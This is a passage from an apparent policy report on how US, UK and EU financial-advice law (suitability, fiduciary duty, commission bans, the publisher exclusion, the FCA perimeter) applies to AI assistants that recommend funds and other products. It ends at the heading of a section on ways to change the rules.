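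Most of the "no" answers apply only if the firm has the cheaper fund available. A broker that sells only its own 0.75% fund must disclose that limit and keep it from leading the firm to put its own interest ahead of the customer's, but the broker need not send the customer to a competitor. The SEC does not expect brokers to disclose every limited menu, since almost all of them have one. An assistant connected to five of 40 fund providers could therefore follow the American broker's rule and still leave out the best fund. The European standard for independent advice is the only one in the table that directly addresses this problem, and the "sufficient range" it requires need not include all 40 providers.

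Every standard works better when the assistant knows the user's circumstances. Suppose the user owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Investing $5,000 at 5.95% instead of repaying the card leaves the user about $700 worse off after one year. Choosing the more expensive fund for the whole $10,000 costs $70 in the same year. An assistant that ranks the funds perfectly but never asks about debt could miss a loss ten times as large as the one it prevents.

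### Products without a suitability duty

FINRA's rule covers only recommendations of securities, such as shares, bonds and funds. People also ask assistants about many other financial products, and the protection they get depends heavily on the product and the country.

| Product | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | Regulation Best Interest, or an adviser's fiduciary duty | MiFID II suitability | Suitability, with a commission ban |
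| Pensions | Fiduciary duty for some workplace advice; Regulation Best Interest for securities in personal accounts | Mostly national law | Suitability, with a commission ban |
| Mortgages | No general federal suitability duty, but a ban on steering | Suitability, if the firm gives advice | Suitability, if the firm gives advice |
| Insurance | Best-interest rules for annuities in most states; little for home or car cover | Must match the customer's stated needs; suitability for policies that are investments | Advice must be suitable, and commission is allowed |
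| Credit cards | None | Suitability for advice, under rules that apply from November 2026 | A recommended product must not be unsuitable |
| Savings accounts | None | None for ordinary accounts | No suitability test, but the Consumer Duty applies |

These duties bind only the firms each law covers. American protection is weakest for credit cards, where OpenAI and Intuit plan to take users from a recommendation to an application inside ChatGPT.

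The American rule for mortgages is narrower than suitability but comes closer to neutrality. A loan officer or broker may not steer a borrower to a loan because it pays the officer or broker more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest, and may not earn more for arranging worse terms. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which mortgage is best for the borrower, so a regulator could write a similar rule for credit cards without first deciding what makes a card suitable.

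### Whether the standards change advice

In 2008, researchers sent trained actors on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Each actor presented one of several portfolios. Some reflected mistakes that advisers could profit from, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others left advisers little to earn, such as a mix of index funds with very low fees. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) found in *The Market for Financial Advice* that the advisers often reinforced the mistakes they could profit from. The advisers also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had diversified, low-fee portfolios.

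That is a poor result for a regulated profession, though the study did not compare advisers under different legal standards. Research on variable annuities offers better evidence on that question. A variable annuity is an insurance contract that invests the buyer's money in funds and often carries high fees, and insurers usually pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) estimates that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

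In 2016, the US Department of Labor issued a rule to hold brokers who advise on retirement savings to a fiduciary standard. According to Egan and colleagues, sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, and sales became more sensitive to expenses. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, before it had fully taken effect, so much of the change came from firms preparing for a duty that few ever had to meet. The effect of the legal standard is hard to separate from the effects of publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

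Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi found a smaller but more cleanly measured effect in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*. Courts in some US states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers and courts in others don't, so they compared annuity sales near state borders. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year. If it did the same for the more expensive fund in the running case, the user would have about $1,350 more after 20 years. That is roughly a third of the gap between the two funds, so on this evidence the duty reduces the harm but leaves much of it in place.

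Some bad advice is sincere. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero examined Canadian advisers' own accounts. The advisers traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds for themselves, much as they did for their clients. A ban on conflicts of interest would not correct the beliefs behind these choices, nor would it correct a model that recommends well-known brands when nobody pays for the recommendation. Loyalty rules address an adviser's motives, so a duty of care has to address these mistakes.

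### The commission ban and the advice gap

The UK tried a stronger remedy than disclosure when it banned commission. In a 2014 review for the FCA, the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions fell after the ban, which suggests that the payments had been influencing advice. The reform also raised the qualifications advisers needed, so the ban was not the only change.

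Critics blame the ban for pushing out smaller customers. The number of retail investment advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, although some banks had other reasons to stop advising ordinary savers. The Financial Advice Market Review (2016), by the Treasury and the FCA, reported that in 2015, 32% of advice firms wanted clients with more than £100,000, up from 13% two years earlier.

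Suppose advice costs a flat $1,000 and its only benefit is to move someone from the more expensive index fund to the cheaper one. On the growth figures used earlier, the advice pays for itself over 20 years only if the person has more than about $8,050 to invest. Anyone with less would end up richer by skipping the adviser and buying the more expensive fund. Commission used to hide the cost of advice by spreading it through the product's charges, and the total was often higher.

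The objection that a ban on commission makes small customers unprofitable is much weaker for an assistant, because answering one more question costs its maker very little. A ban could still reduce access if referral fees pay for a free service, but a company that makes this argument should be able to show how much of its revenue comes from financial recommendations.

### Regulating conflicts built into software

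Robo-advisers can have conflicts of interest even though many charge a percentage of the customer's savings and no commission, which was supposed to remove the salesperson's conflict. In *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, Feng, Li and Liu (2025) describe how a platform can favour its own company's funds, earn money from the way it routes trades, or design its opening questionnaire to sell a premium service.

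In June 2022 three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee. The robo-adviser kept part of each customer's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank then lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave customers with lower returns for the same risk. The conflict of interest lay in a setting that applied to every customer, and no individual recommendation looked suspicious.

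A year later, the SEC proposed a rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), that would have required brokers and investment advisers to "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" conflicts in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The SEC was mainly concerned that a system that puts the firm's interest first can reach many people quickly. The proposal also covered interactions that stop short of a recommendation, such as a design that prompts people to trade more.

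In the commission model, the payment moves the adviser's threshold. Disclosure explains the shift to the customer but doesn't reverse it, while neutralising the conflict returns the threshold to 0.5. *Algorithmic Allegiances*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, called neutralising the conflict a major departure from the SEC's usual reliance on full disclosure.

The SEC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 to release the proposal for comment. InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts* (2023) quoted a critic who saw "hostility toward technology" in it. Critics were right that the proposal was broad. The SEC listed not only large language models but also technologies that use lookup tables and historical data, so a firm might have had to examine an ordinary spreadsheet for conflicts.

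In June 2025 the SEC, under new leadership, withdrew this proposal along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) does not evaluate the idea and states only that any future action would need a new proposal. Existing duties still apply to brokers and advisers who use AI, but no SEC rule requires a firm to neutralise a conflict inside its software when disclosure and the ordinary best-interest duties would suffice.

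### What an assistant would have to ask, record and compare

An assistant that met these standards would hold a different conversation with the user who has $10,000. Before naming a fund, it would have to find out:

- the user's age, income, savings, debts and tax position
- what the money is for, and when the user will need it
- whether the user could cover an emergency without selling the fund
- how large a loss the user could afford, and how large a loss the user would tolerate
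- what the user already owns, and what it would cost to leave it
- how much the user knows about investing

The conversation doesn't have to be long, because assistants can read some of this information from linked accounts and skip questions that don't matter. The SEC says advisers may generally rely on what a client tells them, and nothing suggests that software would need to investigate its users more thoroughly. But investors in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues most often sent a single message. Many users would find six questions annoying, so a company that measures satisfaction would have a reason not to ask them.

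| Task | What the standards demand | Where an assistant could do better | Where it could do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Learn enough about the customer to judge the fit | It can ask every customer the same questions and check linked accounts | It can guess what the user left out, and the answer will still sound confident |
| Record | US brokers keep what they collect and provide for at least six years | It can store the whole conversation | The reason that a model gives may not be what produced its answer |
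| Compare | Weigh costs, risks and reasonable alternatives | It can check the fees of every fund it has data on | It sees only some providers and tends to favour familiar names |
| Monitor | Review the investments where the relationship calls for it | It can check a linked account every day | It usually acts only when the user writes |

To reconstruct why an assistant recommended a fund, a regulator would need the model version, its hidden instructions, the pages and partner data it consulted, and the payment arrangements in effect that day, as well as the transcript. Because companies replace models often and the same question can produce different answers within minutes, a firm might need to keep old versions running for testing.

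According to the SEC, an adviser's duty to monitor depends on the nature of the relationship with the client. A person who pays a monthly fee and leaves a bank account linked to an AI assistant seems to have a continuing relationship with it. If that person later runs up card debt, a loyal human adviser would bring it up, but an assistant that waits for a question would not.

Human advisers are a low benchmark for personal advice. Feng and colleagues cite a study of Canadian households in which the adviser's characteristics explained more about a client's portfolio than the client's age, time horizon or risk tolerance. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, about 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust with age. In Ross and Lo's audit, GPT-5.4 at least gave weight to several facts about the client.

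Brokers and AI assistants also respond differently to money. For brokers, the SEC suggests capping or leveling commissions across similar products, among other methods. That would do little for an assistant, because the size of the commission barely affected the models in the flight experiments. Withholding payment information from the model would work better.

### Proposals for fiduciary AI

Legal scholars proposed fiduciary duties for technology companies before chatbots became popular. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that companies that gather personal data resemble doctors and lawyers, because people have to reveal a lot to them and cannot check what they do with the information. Balkin proposed that these companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, although narrower ones than a doctor's.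 He also argued that American free-speech law could allow these duties, because courts already accept limits on what professionals may do with their clients' information.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, 2023) turns fiduciary duty into an engineering procedure whose steps auditors can check. The designer identifies the context in which the system operates and the people it serves, then assesses those people's best interests. The system must be loyal to those interests and show the care that the context calls for.

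It is hard to identify whom the system serves because OpenAI's Model Spec ranks developers' instructions above users'. A fiduciary assistant would need an exception that neither OpenAI nor a developer could override, so that a partner's instructions never outweighed the user's interests.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on a chatbot's design and the impression it gives, whereas Balkin bases it on the data a company holds. A system that behaves like an attentive adviser invites the trust people place in advisers, and its maker should take on the obligations that go with that trust. For example, a platform that has received money from payday lenders would have to disclose this to a user who asks about small-business loans. When a conflict is serious enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why.

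The SEC presumes that a broker breaks its disclosure duty if it calls itself an "adviser" without registering as one, because the word suggests an advisory relationship that does not exist. A chatbot that asks about someone's retirement and then calls a product "my pick" can give the same impression without using the word.

Erickson answers three likely objections. The first is that a tool cannot owe loyalty, and Erickson replies that the companies behind it can. The second is that such duties may not be feasible, and Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices manage with them and that AI companies do not lack money. The third is that the assistant would nanny its users, and Erickson replies that a fiduciary can warn people and still respect their choices.

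The answer on feasibility is the weakest. A lawyer takes on a defined matter for a known client, while an assistant answers questions on every subject for hundreds of millions of people. Limiting the duty to personal recommendations of financial products would remove much of the difficulty, and the adviser standards show that such a duty can be defined specifically.

### Khan and Pozen's criticism

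Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen attacked Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They made several arguments:

- Directors of a company already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A duty to users would conflict with them whenever betraying users is profitable.
- A doctor's income does not depend on exploiting patients, but a company that sells targeted advertising earns money by using people's data and holding their attention. Loyalty would require it to abandon its business.
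- The proposed duties are too vague to enforce.
- The language of trust could draw attention away from remedies that reduce the companies' power, such as competition law or limits on their business models.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law while pursuing profit, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. He added that fiduciary duties could work alongside competition law. Andrew Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), noted that many companies with shareholders already owe duties to their customers. Large asset managers, for example, are fiduciaries for their clients, and their directors do not break the law by complying with that duty.

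That seems a good answer to the argument about shareholders. The argument about business models is harder to dismiss, but it applies to some companies more than others. A subscription service that takes no money from product providers could become a fiduciary for its financial recommendations without changing much. If an assistant earned referral fees on credit cards, its maker might have to give them up, and Khan and Pozen would be right that the duty threatens the business itself. Britain made investment advisers give up commissions from product providers in 2012, and the profession survived, though it shrank.

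A duty of loyalty is less vague for financial advice than it was for social media. Regulators have already worked out when an adviser may recommend the more expensive of two similar funds, whereas nobody had a settled view of what a loyal news feed would look like. Khan and Pozen's warning about distraction still applies, because a loyal assistant connected to only five providers would be a poor guide to the market.

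### Duty without liability

Andrew Lo, the MIT finance professor who wrote the portfolio audit with Ross, argues that a fiduciary duty has no force without liability. A person who breaks the duty can lose money, a licence and a career, but a chatbot cannot. Instructing a model to act as a fiduciary, however well it follows the instruction, therefore creates no duty unless someone is liable when it fails.

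Most companies that make assistants try to avoid that position. OpenAI, for example, tells users that its finance feature does not replace professional advice. Licensed advisers have much less room for such disclaimers. The SEC sees few, if any, circumstances in which an adviser could lawfully ask an ordinary client to sign away claims that the law protects, and FINRA does not let brokers disclaim their suitability duties.

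Even for human advisers, liability has more gaps than the word "fiduciary" suggests. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that clients who sue under the federal Investment Advisers Act can cancel the contract and recover their fees, but cannot win damages. Neither Regulation Best Interest nor the UK's Consumer Duty gave customers a new right to sue. Customers rely instead on arbitration, ombudsmen, state law and the regulators.

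The running case shows how much these standards depend on enforcement. If the provider of the more expensive fund pays the assistant's maker $60 for each account and the user eventually loses $3,945, the maker profits from steering as long as fewer than one steered user in 66 wins full compensation. The actual share would be even lower, because few users would ever discover the loss. Compensation claims alone are therefore a weak deterrent. A regulator that can inspect the system does not have to wait for customers to notice, and one fine can cover everyone a setting affected, as Schwab's settlement did.

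## Whether current financial law applies to general-purpose assistants

Fines and compensation claims can deter steering only if a law covers the company behind the assistant. The suitability and loyalty standards apply to people the law defines as advisers, and lawmakers wrote those definitions with human advisers and newsletters in mind. No court in the US, the UK or the EU appears to have ruled on whether the maker of a general-purpose assistant meets those definitions.

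### The American definition of an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone who advises others about securities, is in the business of doing so, and receives compensation for it. The SEC interprets all three requirements broadly, as it explained in 1987.

Shares in an index fund are securities, so "buy the 0.05% fund" is advice about securities. Credit cards, savings accounts and car insurance are not securities, so an assistant could recommend them without making its company an investment adviser.

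A company can count as an investment adviser even if advice is not its main business. The SEC looks at whether it presents itself as an adviser, charges a definable fee for advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely. A company whose assistant answers money questions from millions of people a month would find it hard to argue that it rarely gives specific advice.

Compensation means any economic benefit, including one that comes from someone other than the client, and it need not be a separate fee for advice. A monthly subscription covering everything the assistant does therefore probably counts, and the $60 that Fund B's provider pays in the running case certainly would. Advertising is less clear, because the advertiser pays for a view or a click and the user pays nothing for the answer, but the SEC's wording is broad enough to include it.

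So a chatbot that names funds seems to meet all three parts. The Act excludes several groups, such as lawyers and accountants whose investment advice is incidental to their profession. An AI company could plausibly use only the exclusion for publishers.

### Lowe and the publisher exclusion

Christopher Lowe ran an advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration in 1981, after he had been convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money. He went on selling investment newsletters, one of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court held, without dissent, that he did not need to register to publish them. Caspi, Felber and Gillis, in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, summarise the three conditions that a publication has to meet:

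1. its advice is impersonal, meaning not tailored to a particular client's needs;
2. it is "bona fide", containing disinterested commentary and not promotion;
3. it has a general and regular circulation, and does not appear only when some market event makes a tip profitable.

The first condition divides chatbot answers into two groups. If a user asks which S&P 500 fund has the lowest fee, everyone who asks should get much the same answer, and that answer resembles a line in a newsletter. If the user adds that she is 45, has $10,000 and wants to retire at 65, an answer that uses those facts is not impersonal. The trial judge in Lowe's case had let him keep publishing but barred him from advising subscribers individually by telephone, by letter or in person, and a chat is more like a telephone call than a newsletter.

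The second condition connects the exclusion to neutrality. Ordinary labelled advertisements should not matter much, since newspapers carry them too. But if the assistant's maker took undisclosed money for recommending Fund B, the commentary would no longer be disinterested, and the maker would weaken its best defence against having to register.

The third condition hardly makes sense for a chatbot, which answers on request rather than publishing on a schedule. It is meant to exclude tipsters who promote a stock and then disappear, and an assistant that is always available does not behave that way.

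The nearest precedent is probably *SEC v. Park* (2000). Yun Soo Oh Park, known online as Tokyo Joe, charged subscribers for stock picks sent by email and posted in a chat room, and the SEC alleged that he secretly traded ahead of them. Park relied on *Lowe* in asking the court to dismiss the claim that he was an adviser. The judge refused, partly because individual messages could amount to personal advice and partly because someone with a hidden stake is not disinterested. Park later settled, so the court never fully decided the point.

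### When the assistant can see the accounts

Linked accounts make the publisher argument much harder to sustain. When OpenAI's personal finance feature can see a user's balances, investments and debts, a recommendation based on them is highly personal advice. Three justices in *Lowe* wrote separately that a professional is someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs. A loyal human adviser does this, and people presumably want the same from an assistant that can read their bank statements.

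OpenAI could stay outside the definition by limiting what the feature does. Advice on budgeting, or on which debt to pay off first, is not advice about securities. The definition becomes relevant when the assistant tells a user to sell one fund and buy another. OpenAI's statement that the feature does not replace professional advice helps show that the company does not present itself as an adviser. But that is only one of the SEC's alternative criteria, and regularly giving specific advice is another.

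If an assistant also carried out its own recommendations, that would remove most of the remaining doubt about whether it is an investment adviser. In 2006 the SEC settled a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher whose subscribers could have brokers carry out its recommendations automatically. The SEC considered that this arrangement made the publisher an unregistered adviser.

The obstacle to registering AI companies as investment advisers would be the fiduciary duty that comes with the status. The SEC already has a registration category for advisers who work only through an interactive website, which it created in 2002 and updated in 2024 to include mobile apps. AI companies could also argue that the First Amendment protects what their models write. The justices who wrote separately in *Lowe* thought that personal advice gets less protection than a newsletter, but in 2018 the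 Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category, so the question is less settled than it was.

The Labor Department uses its own 1975 test to decide whether someone giving advice on retirement savings is a fiduciary. The advice must be individualised, regular, and given with a mutual understanding that it will be a primary basis for the person's decisions. An AI company whose terms reject that understanding will probably not meet the test, even if users rely completely on its assistant. The department tried to replace the test in 2024, but federal courts in Texas suspended the new rule before it took effect.

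American regulators have aimed their guidance on generative AI largely at firms they already license. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA reminds brokers that its rules apply to AI tools and agents as they do to other technology. This guidance matters for a broker that builds a chatbot but does not bind a chatbot maker that is not a broker. However, a chatbot maker that took a fee for each securities purchase might have to register as a broker, because regulators treat payment per transaction as a strong sign that a company is acting as one.

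If a court found that an assistant's maker was an unregistered adviser, clients who sued under the Act could recover only their fees. The user in the running case lost about $3,900 but would get back $240, the price of a year on a $20-a-month plan. A user on a free plan would have no fee to recover. The SEC could still seek penalties, so the finding would do more to deter makers than to compensate users.

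### The British tests

UK law regulates financial activities, and Mills notes that the FCA can do so whether the company behind them is a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist". Carrying on a regulated activity by way of business without authorisation is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. Four tests matter for an assistant.

The first is advising on investments, which means advising someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. "Buy Fund A" names a particular investment, but "consider an index fund" does not. Since 2018, only personal recommendations have counted as advice for firms that already hold a licence, but the wider definition still applies to unlicensed companies. A bank could therefore call Fund A a good fund without giving regulated advice, while an unlicensed company that said the same might be committing an offence. The law excludes newspapers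 and regularly updated news services whose main purpose is not investment advice, but a private reply to one person is not obviously either.

The second requirement is acting by way of business, which Mills explains as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. The test is a little harder to meet for investment advice, because the company must be in the business of that kind of activity. An assistant's maker can argue that its business is answering questions in general. A dentist could similarly claim to be in the business of dentistry, but that argument would be weak if the dentist recommended funds to paying patients every day.

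The third activity, arranging, covers helping to bring about a deal. Explaining a fund does not count, but a button that copies the user's details into a provider's application form might, particularly if the provider pays for it. Credit broking, the equivalent for loans, has a lower threshold. Introducing a person to a lender in the course of business is enough, which is why British loan comparison sites hold FCA licences.

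The last is financial promotion. Only an authorised firm may invite or induce people to invest, or approve someone else's invitation, unless an exemption applies. A warm recommendation of Fund B that its provider has paid for looks very much like an inducement, while a plain table of fees is not one.

### The FCA's position in 2026

The FCA has so far put general-purpose assistants outside these tests. Its perimeter report of March 2026, which lists problems at the edge of its remit, included them for the first time. The FCA concluded that people who use assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude "aren't receiving regulated advice" and have no access to the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. A model deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside the perimeter. The FCA listed general-purpose assistants among issues outside its perimeter,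 not among changes the perimeter needs, and chose to focus on consumer understanding.

At a meeting on 30 April, the minister responsible and the FCA's chief executive agreed to work together to understand how AI affects the regulatory perimeter, but ministers did not push for more (HM Treasury, 2026).

In his report of 6 July 2026, Mills asked the FCA to go further and review how people use general-purpose assistants for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm could result, and how the tests for advice, business, arranging and promotion apply inside a conversation. He wanted the review done within three to six months, so between early October and 6 January 2027. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter, or change nothing. Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now (Kirk, Toms and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *FCA’s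 Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*).

On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA was building six of the seven Mills recommendations into its current work and set no deadline for the disclaimers. Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported. This is consistent with the FCA's general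 policy that it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI".

The FCA took a firmer tone in November on AI agents, meaning assistants that act as well as answer. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is aimed at banks, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice, financial promotion, credit broking and payment services among the activities that may need a licence. Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. The FCA also acknowledged that a model's use of personal context makes the legal questions more complex. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) places the regulatory line where an agent goes from giving information to moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. An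 app can cross that line gradually as its maker adds functions to what began as an information service (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026).

The FCA appears not to have published the outcome of the perimeter review by early December. It has already ruled out asking for legislation, so only two of Mills's three options seem to remain, and neither would change the perimeter.

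### Whether the FCA is overlooking a breach

Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes the FCA's reading. In August, he described in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* how he had asked several widely available models for discrete pieces of financial advice. He said the conclusion that their users are not receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny".

The tests give this argument a good deal of support. The FCA's explanation in March was that general-purpose tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice", but the legal question is what a company does, not what it set out to build. If an assistant asks a user about her age, debts and goals and then tells her to buy Fund A, it has done what a licensed adviser does. The FCA itself took this activity-based view in November, when it said that a company cannot escape regulation by calling itself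 a technology provider. The March explanation is also weaker now, because two months later OpenAI launched a feature that is set up to help with personal finance. The feature launched only in the US, but a British version would be difficult to describe as general-purpose.

Three points make it uncertain whether current law applies. The business test for investment advice might not cover a company that answers questions on every subject. UK law also has an exclusion for overseas firms advising people who approached them first, which could protect a company that serves British users from abroad. And if a company tells its assistant not to recommend particular investments, an occasional lapse is weak evidence that the company is in the business of giving advice. These uncertainties are a decent reason for a regulator not to start with a prosecution, but a weaker reason for telling the public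 flatly that the advice is unregulated.

A finding of breach would also affect other firms, because under the 2000 Act a customer can sometimes undo a purchase from a licensed provider if an unlicensed adviser brought it about. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal used this rule to unwind the pension of a lorry driver whom an unlicensed introducer had steered into storage units, at a cost of about £52,000. If chatbots were unlicensed advisers, fund providers might face similar claims. A court can let the provider off, depending on whether the provider knew that the introducer was breaking the law. A provider that did not know its customer had consulted ChatGPT should be safe, but a partner that pays for placement inside the assistant knows where its customers come from and would be much more exposed.

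Besides legal doubt, there are practical reasons to wait. Few people can get regulated advice, so a licence requirement that made assistants refuse to discuss funds would take help away from people who have no other source of it. Assistants also change every few months, and a rule written for today's chat interfaces might not cover their replacements. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, similarly asked regulators not to add rules for AI agents before they understand the technology. Mills himself did not want the FCA to rush into writing rules.

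Waiting could also make regulation harder, because a regulator can forbid a revenue stream more easily before companies depend on it. Mills warns that referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators act. Britain let investment advisers earn commission for decades before banning it, and the adjustment was painful. Stating now that a paid, personal recommendation of a fund needs a licence would cost assistants' makers almost nothing, since few if any of them sell such recommendations in the UK.

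### The European test

MiFID II, the EU's investment law, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about buying, selling or holding a financial instrument. European regulators break the definition into five questions:

1. Is it a recommendation, and not just information?
2. Does it concern a transaction in a financial instrument?
3. Does the firm present it as suitable for the person, or base it on the person's circumstances?
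4. Does it reach the person in some way other than a message issued exclusively to the public?
5. Is the person an investor or a potential investor?

"Index funds are often cheaper than managed funds" fails the first test. "Since you won't need the money for 20 years, buy Fund A" passes all five. It passes the fourth because a private reply is not issued to the public, and the EU's detailed rules accept that a recommendation delivered over the internet can be personal. Regulators have also said since 2010 that a disclaimer is unlikely to change the nature of a recommendation that a firm presents as right for a particular client. On that view, the disclaimers the FCA is asking for would inform users but would not determine whether a company needs a licence.

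The case for applying MiFID II is again weakest on the business requirement. The directive requires a licence from companies whose regular occupation or business is providing investment services to others professionally. National regulators will be the first to decide whether that includes a company whose assistant also provides recipes and holiday plans.

In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates those regulators, reminded investment firms that they remain responsible when they use AI, including when staff use public tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' approval. In March 2025 it warned investors that public AI tools are not authorised or supervised and have no obligation to act in their best interests. Like the FCA's perimeter report, the warning describes the current state of supervision, but it does not explain why a tool that passes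 all five questions would not need authorisation.

Other EU laws cover products that MiFID II does not. Under the insurance rules, a service that ranks policies is distributing insurance if customers can buy one through it, directly or indirectly. The provider of an assistant that compared car policies and completed the purchase would therefore need to register. Consumer credit rules that began to apply in November 2026 exclude companies that only introduce borrowers to lenders, but include those paid to present offers or help with applications. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not financial recommendations.

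New rules on selling financial services at a distance have applied since 19 June 2026. A seller that uses a chatbot or robo-adviser must let customers reach a human before they sign the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Some products have their own rules on explanations, which take priority. The duty to provide a human falls on whoever sells the product or acts for the seller. Someone who asks ChatGPT which fund to buy and then opens an account on the provider's website can ask the provider for a human, but not OpenAI. If she applied inside the chat and OpenAI acted for the provider, the duty might extend to OpenAI. Even then, the right would have limited value, because the assistant would already have chosen the product by the time a human appeared.

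The table gives the most likely reading of each legal system, although courts have tested almost none of it on AI.

| What the assistant does | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what an index fund is | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Names the cheapest fund, whoever asks | Probably a publisher, if nobody pays for the answer | Arguably advice, under the wider definition for unlicensed companies | Not personal, so no licence |
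| Recommends a fund based on the user's age, debts and goals | Probably investment advice | Looks like advice, but the FCA treats general-purpose tools as outside | Personal recommendation; a licence if this is the company's regular business |
| Introduces the user to a credit card issuer for a fee | No federal licence as a rule | Credit broking, which needs a licence | No licence for a mere introduction |
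| Buys the fund for the user | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The third row is where many conversations end up, and it is also the row with the least certain answers.

### Missing redress and cheap guidance

A person who gets unsuitable advice from a licensed British adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and the ombudsman can order compensation. If the adviser has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay. Someone who gets the same advice from a general-purpose assistant would have to sue a company whose terms disclaim the advice, probably over a few thousand pounds. The FCA's survey of young investors found that 32% wrongly expected the ombudsman or the compensation scheme to cover them if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought it acceptable to invest based on AI output alone (Katten's *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young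 Investors*).

Bringing assistants inside the perimeter would supply the redress but could end the advice. The average losses estimated earlier from the experiment by Greubel and colleagues ($505 with honest advice, $1,432 with none and $2,588 with steering) give a rough idea of the trade-off. If a share *s* of users gets steered answers and the rest get honest ones, the average loss is

$505 + $2,083 × *s*

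which is below $1,432 as long as *s* is less than about 45%. With one user in five steered, the average loss is $922. Silencing the assistants would raise it to $1,432, while stopping the steering and leaving the rest alone would reduce it to $505. These dollar figures are only illustrative, but the gap between the two remedies is large, and it suggests that regulators should aim at the payments and not at the advice.

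Redress is also less useful than it sounds when few people will notice the loss. It is more useful when the harm is quick and obvious, as with an unaffordable loan or an insurance policy that does not cover the claim.

### The complaint from licensed firms

Banks and advisers told Mills that they are not allowed to give the personalised help that unregulated AI platforms already give. Even under targeted support, a bank's suggestions have to suit a whole group of customers, while an assistant can address an individual's card debt. Mills calls this competitive asymmetry and raises the possibility of regulatory arbitrage, where business moves to whoever has the lighter rules.

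The FCA has responded by loosening the rules for licensed firms. On 1 December it published changes meant to help firms support hundreds of thousands more people (FCA, *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions*, 2026). From 2 June 2027, firms will find it easier to advise on a single decision about a pension or savings without reviewing the customer's whole finances (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, 2026). Millions of people already ask general-purpose apps instead, so the licensed alternative will be small by comparison for some time.

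The licensed firms' complaint is partly self-interested, and they have advantages of their own. They can offer customers an ombudsman and a compensation scheme, and they can build their own chatbots. Their strongest point concerns payments from product providers. In the UK, a licensed adviser who recommends Fund B may not keep the $60 from its provider, but that ban does not apply to an assistant's maker outside the regulatory perimeter. Loosening the rules on how much a bank must ask its customers would not close this gap.

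### Four ways to change the rules

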